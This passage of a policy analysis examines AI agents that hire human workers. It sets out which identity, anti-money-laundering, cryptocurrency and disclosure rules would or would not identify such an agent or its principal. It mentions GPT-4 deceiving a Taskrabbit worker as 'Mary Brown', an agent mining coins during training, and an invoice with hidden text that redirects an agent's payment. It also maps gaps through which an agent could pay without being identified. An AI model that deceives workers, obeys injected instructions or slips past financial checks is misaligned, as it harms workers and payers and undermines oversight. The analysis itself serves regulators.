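By May the connector allowed disputes over any payment in escrow. It also offered direct hires, in which the worker is paid automatically if the client does nothing. These features protect workers who have been formally hired, but they would not have helped the researcher with the Instagram task. The connector also supports tasks in which workers upload photos, videos or documents without applying first, which may give dishonest clients another way to collect work without paying.

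RentAHuman has also looked for more conventional customers. According to Y Combinator, its team of three now runs data collection for AI and robotics companies, along with experiments such as a laundromat managed by an AI. The December homepage promotes sign campaigns, design comparisons and user tests. The company probably knows its larger business customers better than an agent that registered itself, because it has to negotiate with them and bill them.

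Mehta and Deshkumar recommended accurate labels for AI clients and human approval for risky tasks. But in October, iProfesional reported that the client's type still depended on what each user declared. As of May, an agent could still register without a human operator.

Stricter rules on RentAHuman might send agents elsewhere. A rival, humanpages, activates agents as soon as they register and lets them offer up to 15 jobs a day, according to its instructions on Socket, a software security site. Agents can verify a social media account or a payment method to earn a trust badge, but this does not change what they are allowed to do. When an agent on RentAHuman pays by card, the bank's check on the cardholder may be the only identity check on the client's side, as on Taskrabbit.

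## What must banks and payment companies know about a payer?

In most card payments, only the bank that issued the card has checked who the payer is. The other firms involved have checked their own customers, who don't include the payer. None of these firms has to find out whether a person or an AI agent placed the order.

### The $25 payment, link by link

Suppose the agent books the parcel errand on Taskrabbit with its principal's debit card. The principal's bank, as the card issuer, approves the charge. A card network such as Visa carries the request and arranges settlement between the banks. A payment processor such as Stripe collects the money for the marketplace, and the worker's share ends up in the worker's bank account.

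| Firm | Whose identity it has checked | What it can see of the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | The principal, around the time the account opened | The amount, the time and the marketplace's name |
| Card network | The banks that belong to the network | The card number, the amount and the banks |
| Payment processor | The marketplace, and workers above an earnings threshold | The card number and the marketplace's account |
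| Marketplace | The worker, and perhaps the client's phone number | The task, the chat and both user accounts |
| Worker's bank | The worker | A deposit from the marketplace or its processor |

The marketplace is the only firm that can read the task, but it knows very little about who is paying. The card issuer knows the payer but sees only a purchase from Taskrabbit, which could be for cleaning or any other task. The two firms would have to compare records to notice that a particular person's card had paid someone to collect a stranger's parcel.

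US banking rules allow a bank to rely on another financial institution to carry out identity checks, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must have a federal regulator and certify every year that it has an anti-money-laundering programme. A marketplace that accepts a card gets no such promise about the cardholder. It learns that the issuer approved the charge and assumes that the issuer checked the cardholder's identity when the account opened.

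If the agent pays the worker by bank transfer instead, no card network or marketplace is involved. The principal's bank has identified the sender and the worker's bank has identified the recipient, but neither bank knows what the payment is for unless someone tells it.

### What a US bank has to establish

Before opening an account, a US bank must normally obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. For Americans, the identification number is a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number. The bank must then be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

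The rule leaves the method largely to the bank. The bank can examine a passport or driving licence, or compare the applicant's details with a credit bureau's records instead. It doesn't have to meet the applicant or match a face to a photograph. It may finish verifying within a reasonable time after the account opens, so a new account could be used to pay for errands before the check is complete.

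For credit cards, a bank may obtain identifying information from a third party instead of the applicant. Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 regulators also let banks get customers' taxpayer numbers this way. This is convenient for honest applicants, but an impostor may also need to know one less detail.

One provision may require a bank to obtain information about individuals with authority or control over a company's account, including those who can sign for it. But this applies only when the bank cannot verify the company by the usual methods. It would not apply to a company with its registration papers in order, even if an AI agent placed all of the company's orders.

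The US government has been reconsidering these rules. In May 2026, the White House's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* gave the Treasury and financial regulators 180 days to consider stronger customer identification requirements. The Treasury's FinCEN issued a proposal on November 17. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), it covers only checks on the people who own or control companies, so it would not change the requirements for individual customers.

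### Processors, money transmitters and prepaid cards

Non-bank businesses that move money are subject to different rules. The eCFR defines a money transmitter as a business that accepts money from one person and sends it to another person or place. Money transmitters must run anti-money-laundering programmes, but the identification rule for banks does not cover them. A separate federal rule requires them to record the sender's details on transfers of $3,000 or more, far above the $25 price of the errand.

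Many firms in the card chain are not money transmitters. The definition excludes a firm that only processes payments for goods or services, by agreement with the seller, through a clearance and settlement system. FinCEN's *Administrative Ruling on Whether a Company That Offers a Payment Mechanism* (2013) stresses that a processor must actually facilitate such a purchase to qualify for this exclusion. The definition also excludes firms that handle money only as an integral part of a service they provide themselves. Whether either exclusion covers a marketplace that holds a client's deposit until the work is done depends on the facts of the case.

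The exclusion for processors is based on the assumption that the processor works for the seller. This fits Taskrabbit, where Stripe asks some workers for documents but leaves checking the client's identity to the card issuer.

Prepaid cards offer a way to pay without a verified account. In 2011, FinCEN began requiring providers and sellers of certain prepaid products to collect customer information. A card falls outside those requirements if it meets all of these conditions:

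- It holds no more than $1,000, and nobody can load, spend or withdraw more than that in a day.
- It cannot send money abroad or to another user's card.
- Nobody can add money to it except through a bank or similar institution.

Cards that work only at a particular shop or chain have a higher limit of $2,000. A shop has its own duties if it sells one person more than $10,000 of prepaid value in a day and has no procedures to prevent such sales.

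A $1,000 card would pay for 40 errands at $25 each, before fees, on any marketplace that accepted it. The buyer could send the agent the card number, so the agent would not need the physical card. But someone has to buy the card first, with cash in a shop or with a payment method that already has an owner, and an agent with no principal would have to find that person. Reloadable cards are less useful for avoiding identification, because 2016 guidance from US banking regulators treats their holders as customers of the issuing bank, subject to the usual identity check.

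### International and European rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 16 covers the information about senders and recipients that should accompany a payment. FATF revised it in June 2025 to make this information more consistent (FATF, 2025).

Most of FATF's revision would not affect the errand. Cross-border payments of more than $1,000 or €1,000 between individuals will have to carry the sender's name, address and date of birth, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF updates standards on payment transparency*. Countries may require less information for smaller payments, as CGAP's *FATF's Revised Travel Rule* explains.

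Card purchases of any size are exempt from the full requirements. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that for these purchases the card number should accompany the payment, and the names and locations of the cardholder's and seller's banks should be available on request. The full requirements apply if someone uses a card for another kind of transfer, such as sending money to a friend. The $25 booking is a purchase of a service, so the worker's side of the payment chain receives a card number but not a name.

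The revised standard also specifies that the payment chain starts with the institution that receives the customer's instruction. This makes it clearer which firm is responsible for information about the payer, but not whether a person or a program gave the instruction. FATF was still consulting on draft guidance in June 2026, and countries have until the end of 2030 to prepare for the changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

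The EU's Anti-Money LaunderingRegulation, adopted in 2024, is due to apply from July 10, 2027. It will bind banks and payment firms directly, whereas earlier EU directives left each country to write its own law. It comes closer than the American rules to covering whoever controls an account, because firms must identify the customer and any person who claims to act on the customer's behalf. That could include an employee who places a company's orders. It probably wouldn't include an AI agent, because software is not a person, and an agent that logs in with the customer's password doesn't claim to be acting for anyone.

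### Companies and their beneficial owners

The account holder can also be a company, which an agent or a principal might use as a front to stay hidden. The bank must then identify the company's *beneficial owners*, meaning each person who owns at least 25 percent of it, plus one person in charge. Every company has between one and five beneficial owners, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026).

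A person's indirect holdings in a company are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20 percent of a company through one business and 16⅔ percent through another, so she is a beneficial owner with 36⅔ percent. Carl and Diane own 16⅔ percent each and are not beneficial owners. If five people each owned 20 percent of a company, the bank would have to identify only the manager.

An AI agent cannot be a beneficial owner under this definition, because only individuals count. A company that an AI runs from day to day can still name a human executive. FinCEN expects that person to be a senior official responsible for how the company operates, and it does not allow companies to name stand-ins.

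The bank gets the names of the company's owners and managers from whoever opens the account, who need not be an owner. It then verifies each person's identity, and a photocopy of a driving licence may be enough for that. But it doesn't have to investigate whether those people own or manage the company unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the claim. Someone with a real licence could therefore pass as the manager of a company that another person, or an AI, controls.

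This rule applies to banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and securities and futures firms, but not to money transmitters. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account. They must still repeat it if they learn facts that make the earlier information unreliable. The November proposal would make this change permanent and stop banks from accepting another type of taxpayer number in place of an owner's Social Security number. Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027.

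Until recently, many American companies also had to report their owners to FinCEN for a government record, whether or not they had a bank account. The Corporate Transparency Act required these reports, but FinCEN exempted all US companies in March 2025. A final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that FinCEN will also delete the information it has collected about Americans. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

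BDO (2026) points out that the retreat did not change what a bank must ask. But if a US front company gives its bank a false owner, there is no longer a federal register that might contradict it. A front that never opens a bank account may not have named its owners to any federal agency or regulated firm. Some states are writing their own laws, but New York's covers only companies formed outside the United States. The loss for identity checks is probably modest, because companies also reported their own owners to the federal register, and people willing to deceive a bank could have deceived FinCEN too.

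### Would transaction monitoring notice?

Banks must also monitor accounts after they open. The Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) describes a customer risk profile, which a bank builds from what it learns when the account opens and uses as a baseline for judging later activity. An account might raise an alert if it belonged to a student and suddenly received business-sized sums, if money arrived from many strangers and left within hours, or if it received repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, since banks must report cash transactions above that amount. Staff review the alert and decide whether to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. Banks generally must file one when the suspicious transactions total at least $5,000.

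An agent would have to pay for 200 errands at $25 each to reach that total, and the bank would still need a reason to find the payments suspicious. Dividing a job into many small errands is also not *structuring*, the offence of arranging cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements, because the agent doesn't pay in cash.

Paying through a marketplace also hides how many people the agent has hired. If it hires 40 workers on one site, the card issuer sees 40 purchases from the same well-known company, which could easily come from a small business in a busy month. With direct transfers, the bank would see 40 new recipients. That is more conspicuous, but sports clubs and small employers also pay many individuals.

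A US executive order of May 2026 could make payments to freelancers look more suspicious. It links low-value transfers abroad to terrorism and drug trafficking, according to Money Laundering News' *Executive Order Signals Major Shift in Federal Expectations* (2026). It also told the Treasury to describe warning signs of off-the-books wages, payroll tax evasion and forced labour, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14406*. A bank that tuned its software to these signs might flag regular small payments to individuals. It would also flag many ordinary businesses, so an analyst would have little in the alerts to distinguish an AI client from a human one.

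Other changes would probably reduce scrutiny of small accounts. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and treat lower-risk ones more lightly. FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026) adds that enforcement would focus on significant or systematic failures. FinCEN had not finalized the proposal by August. If it does, a salaried customer who makes $25 card purchases will presumably be among the customers banks watch least.

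Monitoring is more likely to catch an agent when the agent collects money. If an agent with no principal earned its budget through a human front, that person's account would start receiving payments from unrelated clients and passing them on, which would not fit the profile of, say, a retired teacher. An agent that spends its principal's money from an established account does not create this pattern.

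### Cards for AI agents

During 2025 and 2026, payment companies began to adapt cards for agents. Visa and Mastercard announced in April 2025 that agents would be able to pay with tokens, which are substitute card numbers linked to a customer's existing card. Stripe had already let developers' software create virtual cards for single purchases. Some businesses give their agent an ordinary card, as Andon Labs did with Luna.

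In each case, the verified identity belongs to a person or a company. FinCEN's regulations define a "person" as an individual, a corporation, a trust or another body with legal personality, and an AI agent is none of these. An agent therefore cannot be a bank's customer, although it can use the card of a human or company that is.

The identification rules for banks don't limit how much an agent can spend. The account holder or the card company chooses the restriction, which might be a maximum amount per purchase, a single permitted seller or an expiry date. In the 2023 Taskrabbit test, the limit was the $250 balance on the debit card, enough for about eight bookings like the one GPT-4 made.

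Spending limits reduce the damage from a mistake or a theft, but a $25 errand fits under almost any limit that leaves the agent useful. Restricting which sellers the agent can pay could do more. A company whose agent only buys office supplies could block freelance marketplaces, and the agent could not hire anyone on them with that card. But if the agent's job includes hiring, the account holder has to allow those sites, and this kind of restriction no longer helps.

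### When the account holder did not intend the payment

Payment law decides who bears the loss when money leaves an account against the holder's wishes. In the United States, Regulation E covers consumers' bank accounts and debit cards, while credit cards have different rules. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone else started it without actual authority and the consumer gained nothing from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card or login, the person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

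For credit cards, federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A principal who gave an AI agent a card and later found that it had hired someone to collect another person's parcel would probably have to pay under either set of rules. This is uncertain because both sets were written for people who misuse cards, and courts may treat software differently.

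British law leaves a similar gap, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, a defence and security institute. It describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use different bank details, and the agent follows the instruction.

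One way for the business to seek its money back is to argue that the payment was unauthorised because it never consented to pay the fraudster. But UK law allows a payer to consent in advance, and the bank could reply that the business had authorised the agent to pay invoices. It is unclear how far such consent extends. Permission to pay known suppliers using verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay.

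The other possibility is the reimbursement scheme that Britain introduced in October 2024 for victims who authorise a payment to a fraudster. Very small businesses qualify, but the scheme defines the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading a consumer. In this case the fraudster deceived the software, and the owner never saw the invoice. The payment may therefore fall outside the scheme because no person was deceived, and outside the other form of protection because it looks authorised.

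Neither route fits the unapproved parcel errand well. The reimbursement scheme would not apply, because the worker did the job and deceived nobody. The principal could argue only that the errand exceeded the agent's authority, and would have to do so after the worker had delivered the parcel.

These rules may still affect how carefully banks check for agents. Banks would have a much stronger financial reason to find out when an agent was using an account if they had to refund payments it made without approval than if the customer bore the loss. Banks are already considering how much access to give outside agents. RUSI reports that in October Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers about "rogue agents" and urged them to understand the risk that liability would shift to them.

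## Can an AI pay people in cryptocurrency without being identified?

An AI agent can hold and send cryptocurrency without proving anyone's identity, because it can create the account itself. Most identity checks happen when people convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. An *on-ramp* is a service, usually an exchange, that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an *off-ramp* does the reverse. An agent that earns its coins or receives them as a gift doesn't need an on-ramp. The worker who converts the pay to dollars may then be the only person in the transaction whom any company has identified.

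### Why a self-hosted wallet needs no identity check

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. It lists how many coins belong to each address, which works like an account number. To create an address, software generates a private key, a long secret number, and calculates the address from it. Anyone with the key can spend the coins. No company is involved in creating the address, so nobody can ask for a name or refuse to open the account.

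An account of this kind is a *self-hosted wallet*, controlled by whoever or whatever has the private key. Many people instead use a hosted wallet, for which an exchange keeps the key and the customer logs in, much as with a bank. The exchange can identify that customer, but a self-hosted wallet has no account holder to identify.

### The $25 payment in a stablecoin

If the agent pays for the parcel errand in USDC, as RentAHuman allows, it needs the worker's address and 25 USDC of its own. The agent signs an instruction with its private key and submits it to the network. A *smart contract*, here the blockchain program that keeps the USDC balances, then moves 25 USDC from the agent's address to the worker's.

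| Step | Company involved | Whose identity it checks | How the step can happen without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coins | An exchange, as on-ramp | The buyer | The agent earns the coins or someone sends them |
| Hold the coins | An exchange, if the wallet is hosted | The customer | The agent uses a self-hosted wallet |
| Pay the worker | The stablecoin's issuer, through its smart contract | Nobody, but the issuer may be able to block an address | No check to avoid |
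| Cash out | An exchange, as off-ramp | The worker | The worker spends the coins directly |

If the principal bought the coins from an exchange, the exchange has a record of who the principal is and where it sent the coins, so this route resembles paying by card. American exchanges are often money transmitters, which the banks' identification rule does not cover. They must still have procedures for verifying customers (FinCEN, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

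An agent with no principal could sell a service for cryptocurrency or ask strangers for donations. It could also mine coins, as the Alibaba agent in Krook's paper did during its training. None of these requires an on-ramp. When the worker later sells the 25 USDC, the exchange checks the worker's identity, but this doesn't reveal who paid for the delivery.

### The travel rule

The *travel rule* makes a firm that sends money or cryptocurrency for a customer pass on details of the sender and recipient to the firm at the other end. The amount at which it starts to apply varies:

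- **In the United States**, the threshold is $3,000, the same as for other transfers through money transmitters.
- **Under FATF's global standard**, countries may set a threshold of $1,000 or €1,000 for cryptocurrency. Below it, firms still need the two names and wallet addresses but don't have to verify them unless they suspect something.
- **In the EU**, there is no minimum. Since December 30, 2024, the Transfer of Funds Regulation has covered every transfer between cryptocurrency firms.

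All three versions place the duty on companies. If the agent and the worker both use self-hosted wallets, no company is involved that could collect the details, and the EU regulation explicitly excludes these transfers.

If the worker's address belongs to a European exchange, the exchange has to obtain the sender's details even for a $25 payment. In practice it would have to ask the worker, who knows only the name the client gave. In the 2023 Taskrabbit test, that name would have been "Mary Brown". For transfers above €1,000, the exchange must also assess whether its own customer owns the self-hosted wallet at the other end. This helps catch people secretly moving their own money, but it doesn't identify a stranger who pays them.

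From 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will forbid cryptocurrency firms to keep anonymous accounts or accounts that hide transactions through privacy coins. The ban does not cover companies that supply self-hosted wallet software and have no access to users' coins, so it would have little effect on an agent that can generate its own key.

FATF does not ask countries to write rules for stablecoins on top of those for cryptocurrency firms in general, and few have done so, according to CMS's *FATF* (2026).

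### The GENIUS Act

The main American law on stablecoins is the GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates the companies that issue them. It takes effect on January 18, 2027, together with the main rule from the OCC, which supervises national banks. That rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). FinCEN and other agencies proposed those rules in April and June 2026. Troutman, a law firm, expects the identification rule to be final in 2027 and issuers to have another 12 months to comply. That rule would cover about 50 issuers at first.

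FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that, under the June proposal, an issuer would have to collect much the same details as a bank does before opening a customer's account. But very few stablecoin users would be customers, because issuers mostly sell coins to exchanges, which sell them on to everybody else. Someone who only holds a coin, or sends it to another person through the smart contract, would have no account with the issuer and would not have to identify themselves.

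FinCEN and the other agencies considered this gap and decided to leave it. A duty to identify everyone who moves a coin would apply worldwide, and the agencies call it "nearly impossible" for issuers to carry out. They are probably right, because the smart contract receives an address and a signature but no name. Their examples of activity outside the identification duty include a person paying a vendor from a self-hosted wallet, and the agent's payment to the worker has the same form.

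The April proposal has a similar gap in monitoring. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), by FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, would make issuers report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, up from the current threshold of $2,000. The duty would apply only to an issuer's direct dealings, although FinCEN recognises that most illicit use of stablecoins happens in transfers between other people. FinCEN reasons that issuers often cannot tell who is behind such a transfer, so their reports would contain little of use. It also considered and rejected requiring a report whenever an issuer happened to learn that a transfer was suspicious.

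The proposal would also apply the travel rule to issuers, according to The Paypers' *US stablecoin issuers face BSA AML rules under GENIUS Act*. That would not affect a transfer between two self-hosted wallets either.

### Freezing an agent's coins

One part of the April proposal does affect an agent's own wallet. Issuers would need the technology to block, freeze and reject transfers, including those between strangers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). They would also have to obey court and agency orders to do so. Many issuers can already block an address in their smart contract, which stops its owner from moving the coins. Some can also destroy the coins and issue replacements to a victim.

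A freeze requires a wallet address but not a name, so it works even if nobody knows who controls the wallet. This makes it one of the few financial controls that could stop an agent with no principal, since asking such an agent for a passport would not identify anyone.

Authorities have used freezes and seizures mainly against large frauds. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice asked a court to order the forfeiture of $225.3 million in stablecoins from a laundering network that had made hundreds of thousands of transactions. Prosecutors announced another seizure, of $61 million, in February 2026. An AI agent with a few hundred dollars would be a much smaller target.

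A freeze may also come too late. The issuer can block a wallet quickly by adding its address to a list, but someone first has to notice the wallet, connect it to wrongdoing and persuade the issuer or a court to act. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* points out that issuers would not need a separate programme to monitor transfers between strangers, so many would probably wait for an order. A courier could deliver the parcel in an hour, so a freeze would more likely prevent the agent's next errand than the first.

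An agent could also hold a cryptocurrency that nobody can freeze and convert it to a stablecoin shortly before paying. The GENIUS Act makes this slightly harder by restricting which stablecoins American firms can sell, but an agent can trade elsewhere.

### Wallets and payment protocols for AI agents

Several companies have built payment systems for software that buys things. The best known is x402, which the American exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It uses 402, an old, unused web code that means "payment required". When an agent requests data from a website, the site returns the code with a price and an address. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, and repeats the request. A company called a *facilitator* then submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, so the agent needs no coins except USDC.

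The agent needs no account with the seller, no access key and no human approval, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). For example, the data company Dune sells database queries to agents for $0.05 a credit, without requiring an account, through the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402. The payer doesn't have to be an AI, because anyone who can write a script can use x402, as Hodge (2026) points out in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs.

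Identity checks on an agent's owner depend on the wallet, not the protocol. In August 2026 the corporate card company Ramp let its more than 70,000 business customers connect agents to x402 wallets, according to Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402*. Those agents spend from company budgets, so each one acts for a known business. Other providers hold the keys for their users' agents and fund the wallets from a central pool. Such a provider can refuse a payment or ask for a document, and in the United States it may count as a money transmitter. If an agent uses a self-hosted wallet, there is no wallet provider to make these checks.

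x402 is mostly a way to buy data and computing, not to hire people. But a wallet that can pay a website three cents can also send $25 to a courier, and the seller at the other end of an x402 payment can be an agent that is saving up for one.

### What tracing can and cannot find

Blockchain transfers leave a lasting public record of the amount, the time and both addresses. Analysts use these records to work out which addresses belong together. Ling, Zhou and colleagues did this in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) for 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, between September 2025 and June 2026.

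They mainly looked for wallets that had received their first money from the same source, often in identical amounts. In one case, a funder put in 10,000 USDC and 337 wallets received exactly 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98 percent of what it received back to the funder. Counted individually, the busiest 112 wallets accounted for just over half of all payments, but once wallets were grouped by operator, three operators accounted for that share.

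The same method could expose an agent that hires many people. Anyone could see on a blockchain that one wallet was paying 40 addresses, whereas a card issuer sees only purchases from a marketplace. The agent could create a new wallet for each worker, but funding them all from one source would link them.

Ling and colleagues do not treat a shared source of funds as proof that one operator controls several wallets, because a company that fills its customers' wallets from a central pool leaves the same pattern. They also could not connect 15 percent of the payments to any group.

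An investigator with a perfect map of the wallets would still need companies to supply the names. For example, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in late 2025, and their first coins came from the exchanges Binance and Gate. An investigator with legal powers could ask those exchanges who had withdrawn the money. If an agent's first coins came from mining, or from other self-hosted wallets with no exchange behind them, the investigator could trace the payments all the way back and find only addresses. Tracing them forward might lead to the workers' exchange accounts, and so to the workers, who could describe the job but not the client.

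The ledger also does not record whether software or a person decided to pay. According to Hodge, a simple scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records.

### How much of the x402 trade is real?

Published totals for x402 range from millions to billions of dollars, largely because researchers count different things. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment with the same technical form as an x402 payment on five blockchains in August 2026. Almost all of the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves coins between blockchains. The total is misleading because, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other USDC transfer of its type.

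Ling and colleagues found $772 million in transfers of this type on Base, but known x402 facilitators submitted only $44.1 million of that. More than half of the $44.1 million was fictitious, with wallets paying themselves or money circling within a closed group. Facilitators pay the fees, so anyone can inflate the count almost for free. At most $20.3 million could be genuine trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name.

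Hodge tried to separate agents from other software. He started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments and other suspicious flows, which left $25.6 million of likely commerce. His loose test counted a wallet as an agent if it paid varying amounts averaging less than a dollar. His strict test also required months of activity and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the commerce.

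He puts agents' spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. This appears to match the strict test, since the loose one would give about $120,000 a month over the 16 months he studied. The strict figure would pay for 200 to 440 errands a month at $25 each, across all the agents he counted.

Neither test could detect an agent that mainly hires people, because both exclude wallets with average payments of a dollar or more. Hodge's figures suggest that agents buy little online, but they provide almost no evidence about hiring.

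Earning money through x402 also seems hard. Of the 811 payment addresses that sellers advertised on Base, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median one had earned $3.96 in total. Only 97 had earned $100, enough to pay for four errands. Ling and colleagues found that the largest earners mostly received payments from linked wallets. For now, an agent with no principal may find it harder to earn its first $25 than to spend it anonymously. This obstacle depends on demand for what agents sell, not on identity rules.

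### Should agents be able to pay without an identity check?

The industry argues for open access mainly on grounds of speed and cost. The analysis firm Chainalysis says in Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* that account registration, access keys and human approvals slow down software that makes many purchases. Card fees can exceed the price of a three-cent purchase, while a USDC payment on Base costs less than a cent. Even FinCEN and OFAC see possible benefits for ordinary people, because stablecoins could make payments abroad faster and cheaper. That would matter to a worker whose client is in another country.

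Regulators worry about payments made with no company between payer and recipient. FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) identifies direct transfers between self-hosted wallets as a particular risk. Stablecoins made up 84 percent of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, according to FATF data that Starr (2026) reports, but the share of stablecoin payments that are illicit could be very small. Hodge adds that agents pose a specific problem because their payments are too small to trigger limits on value and too frequent for systems designed around people, and no human approves them at a point where a bank could intervene.

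The two sides are mostly arguing about different payments. Chainalysis found that 87 percent of x402 payments were for ten cents or less, FintecDaily reports. A facilitator could let these small payments through and still ask who is behind a $25 transfer to a person. The largest facilitator on Base handles 64 percent of x402 payments there, so its policy would affect many agents. But an agent can avoid facilitators by paying the network fee itself, which is less than a cent on Base.

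## Must an AI tell a worker that it is an AI?

In the European Union, an AI agent that offers a freelancer work must now disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. American law mostly doesn't require this. California, Utah and Maine each have a *disclosure duty*, a legal requirement to tell people that they are dealing with an AI or a bot, but all three laws are meant mainly to protect customers or voters. Where a disclosure duty does apply, a worker can still take the job after learning that the client is an AI.

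Suppose the agent sends a courier a message that offers $25 to collect the parcel and mentions nothing about who or what is writing.

### The EU duty falls on the agent's maker

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment to the act took effect six days earlier, but the only Article 50 duties it postponed were the separate ones on marking AI-generated content, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

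The duty belongs to the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider must design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI by the time the interaction starts. A message that a human can answer counts as an interaction even if nobody is buying or selling anything, so the duty covers the offer to the courier.

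The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, explicitly cover agents. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, so they must build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. It must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" does not satisfy the duty.

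There are two exceptions. A provider can skip the disclosure if it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this to cases with almost no doubt. A courier reading an ordinary chat message could not be that sure, and even a worker on RentAHuman could not, because most clients there are people. The second exception covers AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover agent.

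A message also falls outside the duty if a person has properly reviewed it and sends it as the courier's main contact. Upwork's official connection requires the user to approve each message, so some messages sent through it might qualify. But the Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review is not enough, and approving a draft without reading it is hardly a proper review.

Article 50(1) places the duty on the agent's maker, so someone who only uses a commercial agent has no obligation under it. That user could tell the agent to call itself Mary and deny being a robot without breaching this provision, but the maker would have to build the agent to refuse.

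A company that builds an agent for its own use is the provider. Andon Labs, the company behind the agent Luna, also has a café in Sweden. The café's lead agent advertised a barista job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). If the agent recruited another barista today, Andon Labs would probably be responsible for the disclosure.

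The duty still applies to an agent published under an open-source licence, but publishing only a model or another component does not create it. If someone assembles an agent at home from free parts, that person may be the only provider. An agent with no principal cannot name a person it acts for.

Disclosure requirements may also be a problem for safety testers. The AI Act excludes testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A separate exclusion covers systems developed solely for scientific research, but a general-purpose model that a company plans to sell would not obviously qualify. If researchers repeated the 2023 Taskrabbit test on a European worker, they might have to make the model disclose that it is an AI, and then they could not observe whether it would lie.

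Article 99 of the act caps fines for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

The client may eventually have a second duty under EU law. The European Commission notes that professional users of a high-risk AI system that makes or assists decisions about people must inform those people of its use. The act's high-risk list includes systems for recruiting and selecting workers, so an agent that ranks couriers might qualify. But the July amendment postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

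### California, Utah and Maine

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, puts the duty on the person who uses the bot. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, using a bot to communicate online with someone in California is illegal if the user:

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
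- aims either to bring about a commercial transaction, in which someone buys or sells goods or services, or to sway a voter.

Hiring the courier probably meets the last condition, because the courier sells a service and the message encourages the sale. A salaried job fits less well, since people don't usually call employment a commercial transaction.

The middle condition is harder to meet. If the parcel, the address and the $25 are all real, the agent has hidden what it is, but the content of its offer is true. A client could argue that the law permits this. The argument would fail if the agent claimed that the parcel belonged to its principal when the principal knew it belonged to somebody else.

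Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is safe from liability. The law puts no duty on online platforms and sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors would have to rely on another statute. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have fixed much of this by requiring a bot to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked, whatever its user intended, with a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. A committee held the bill in August 2025.
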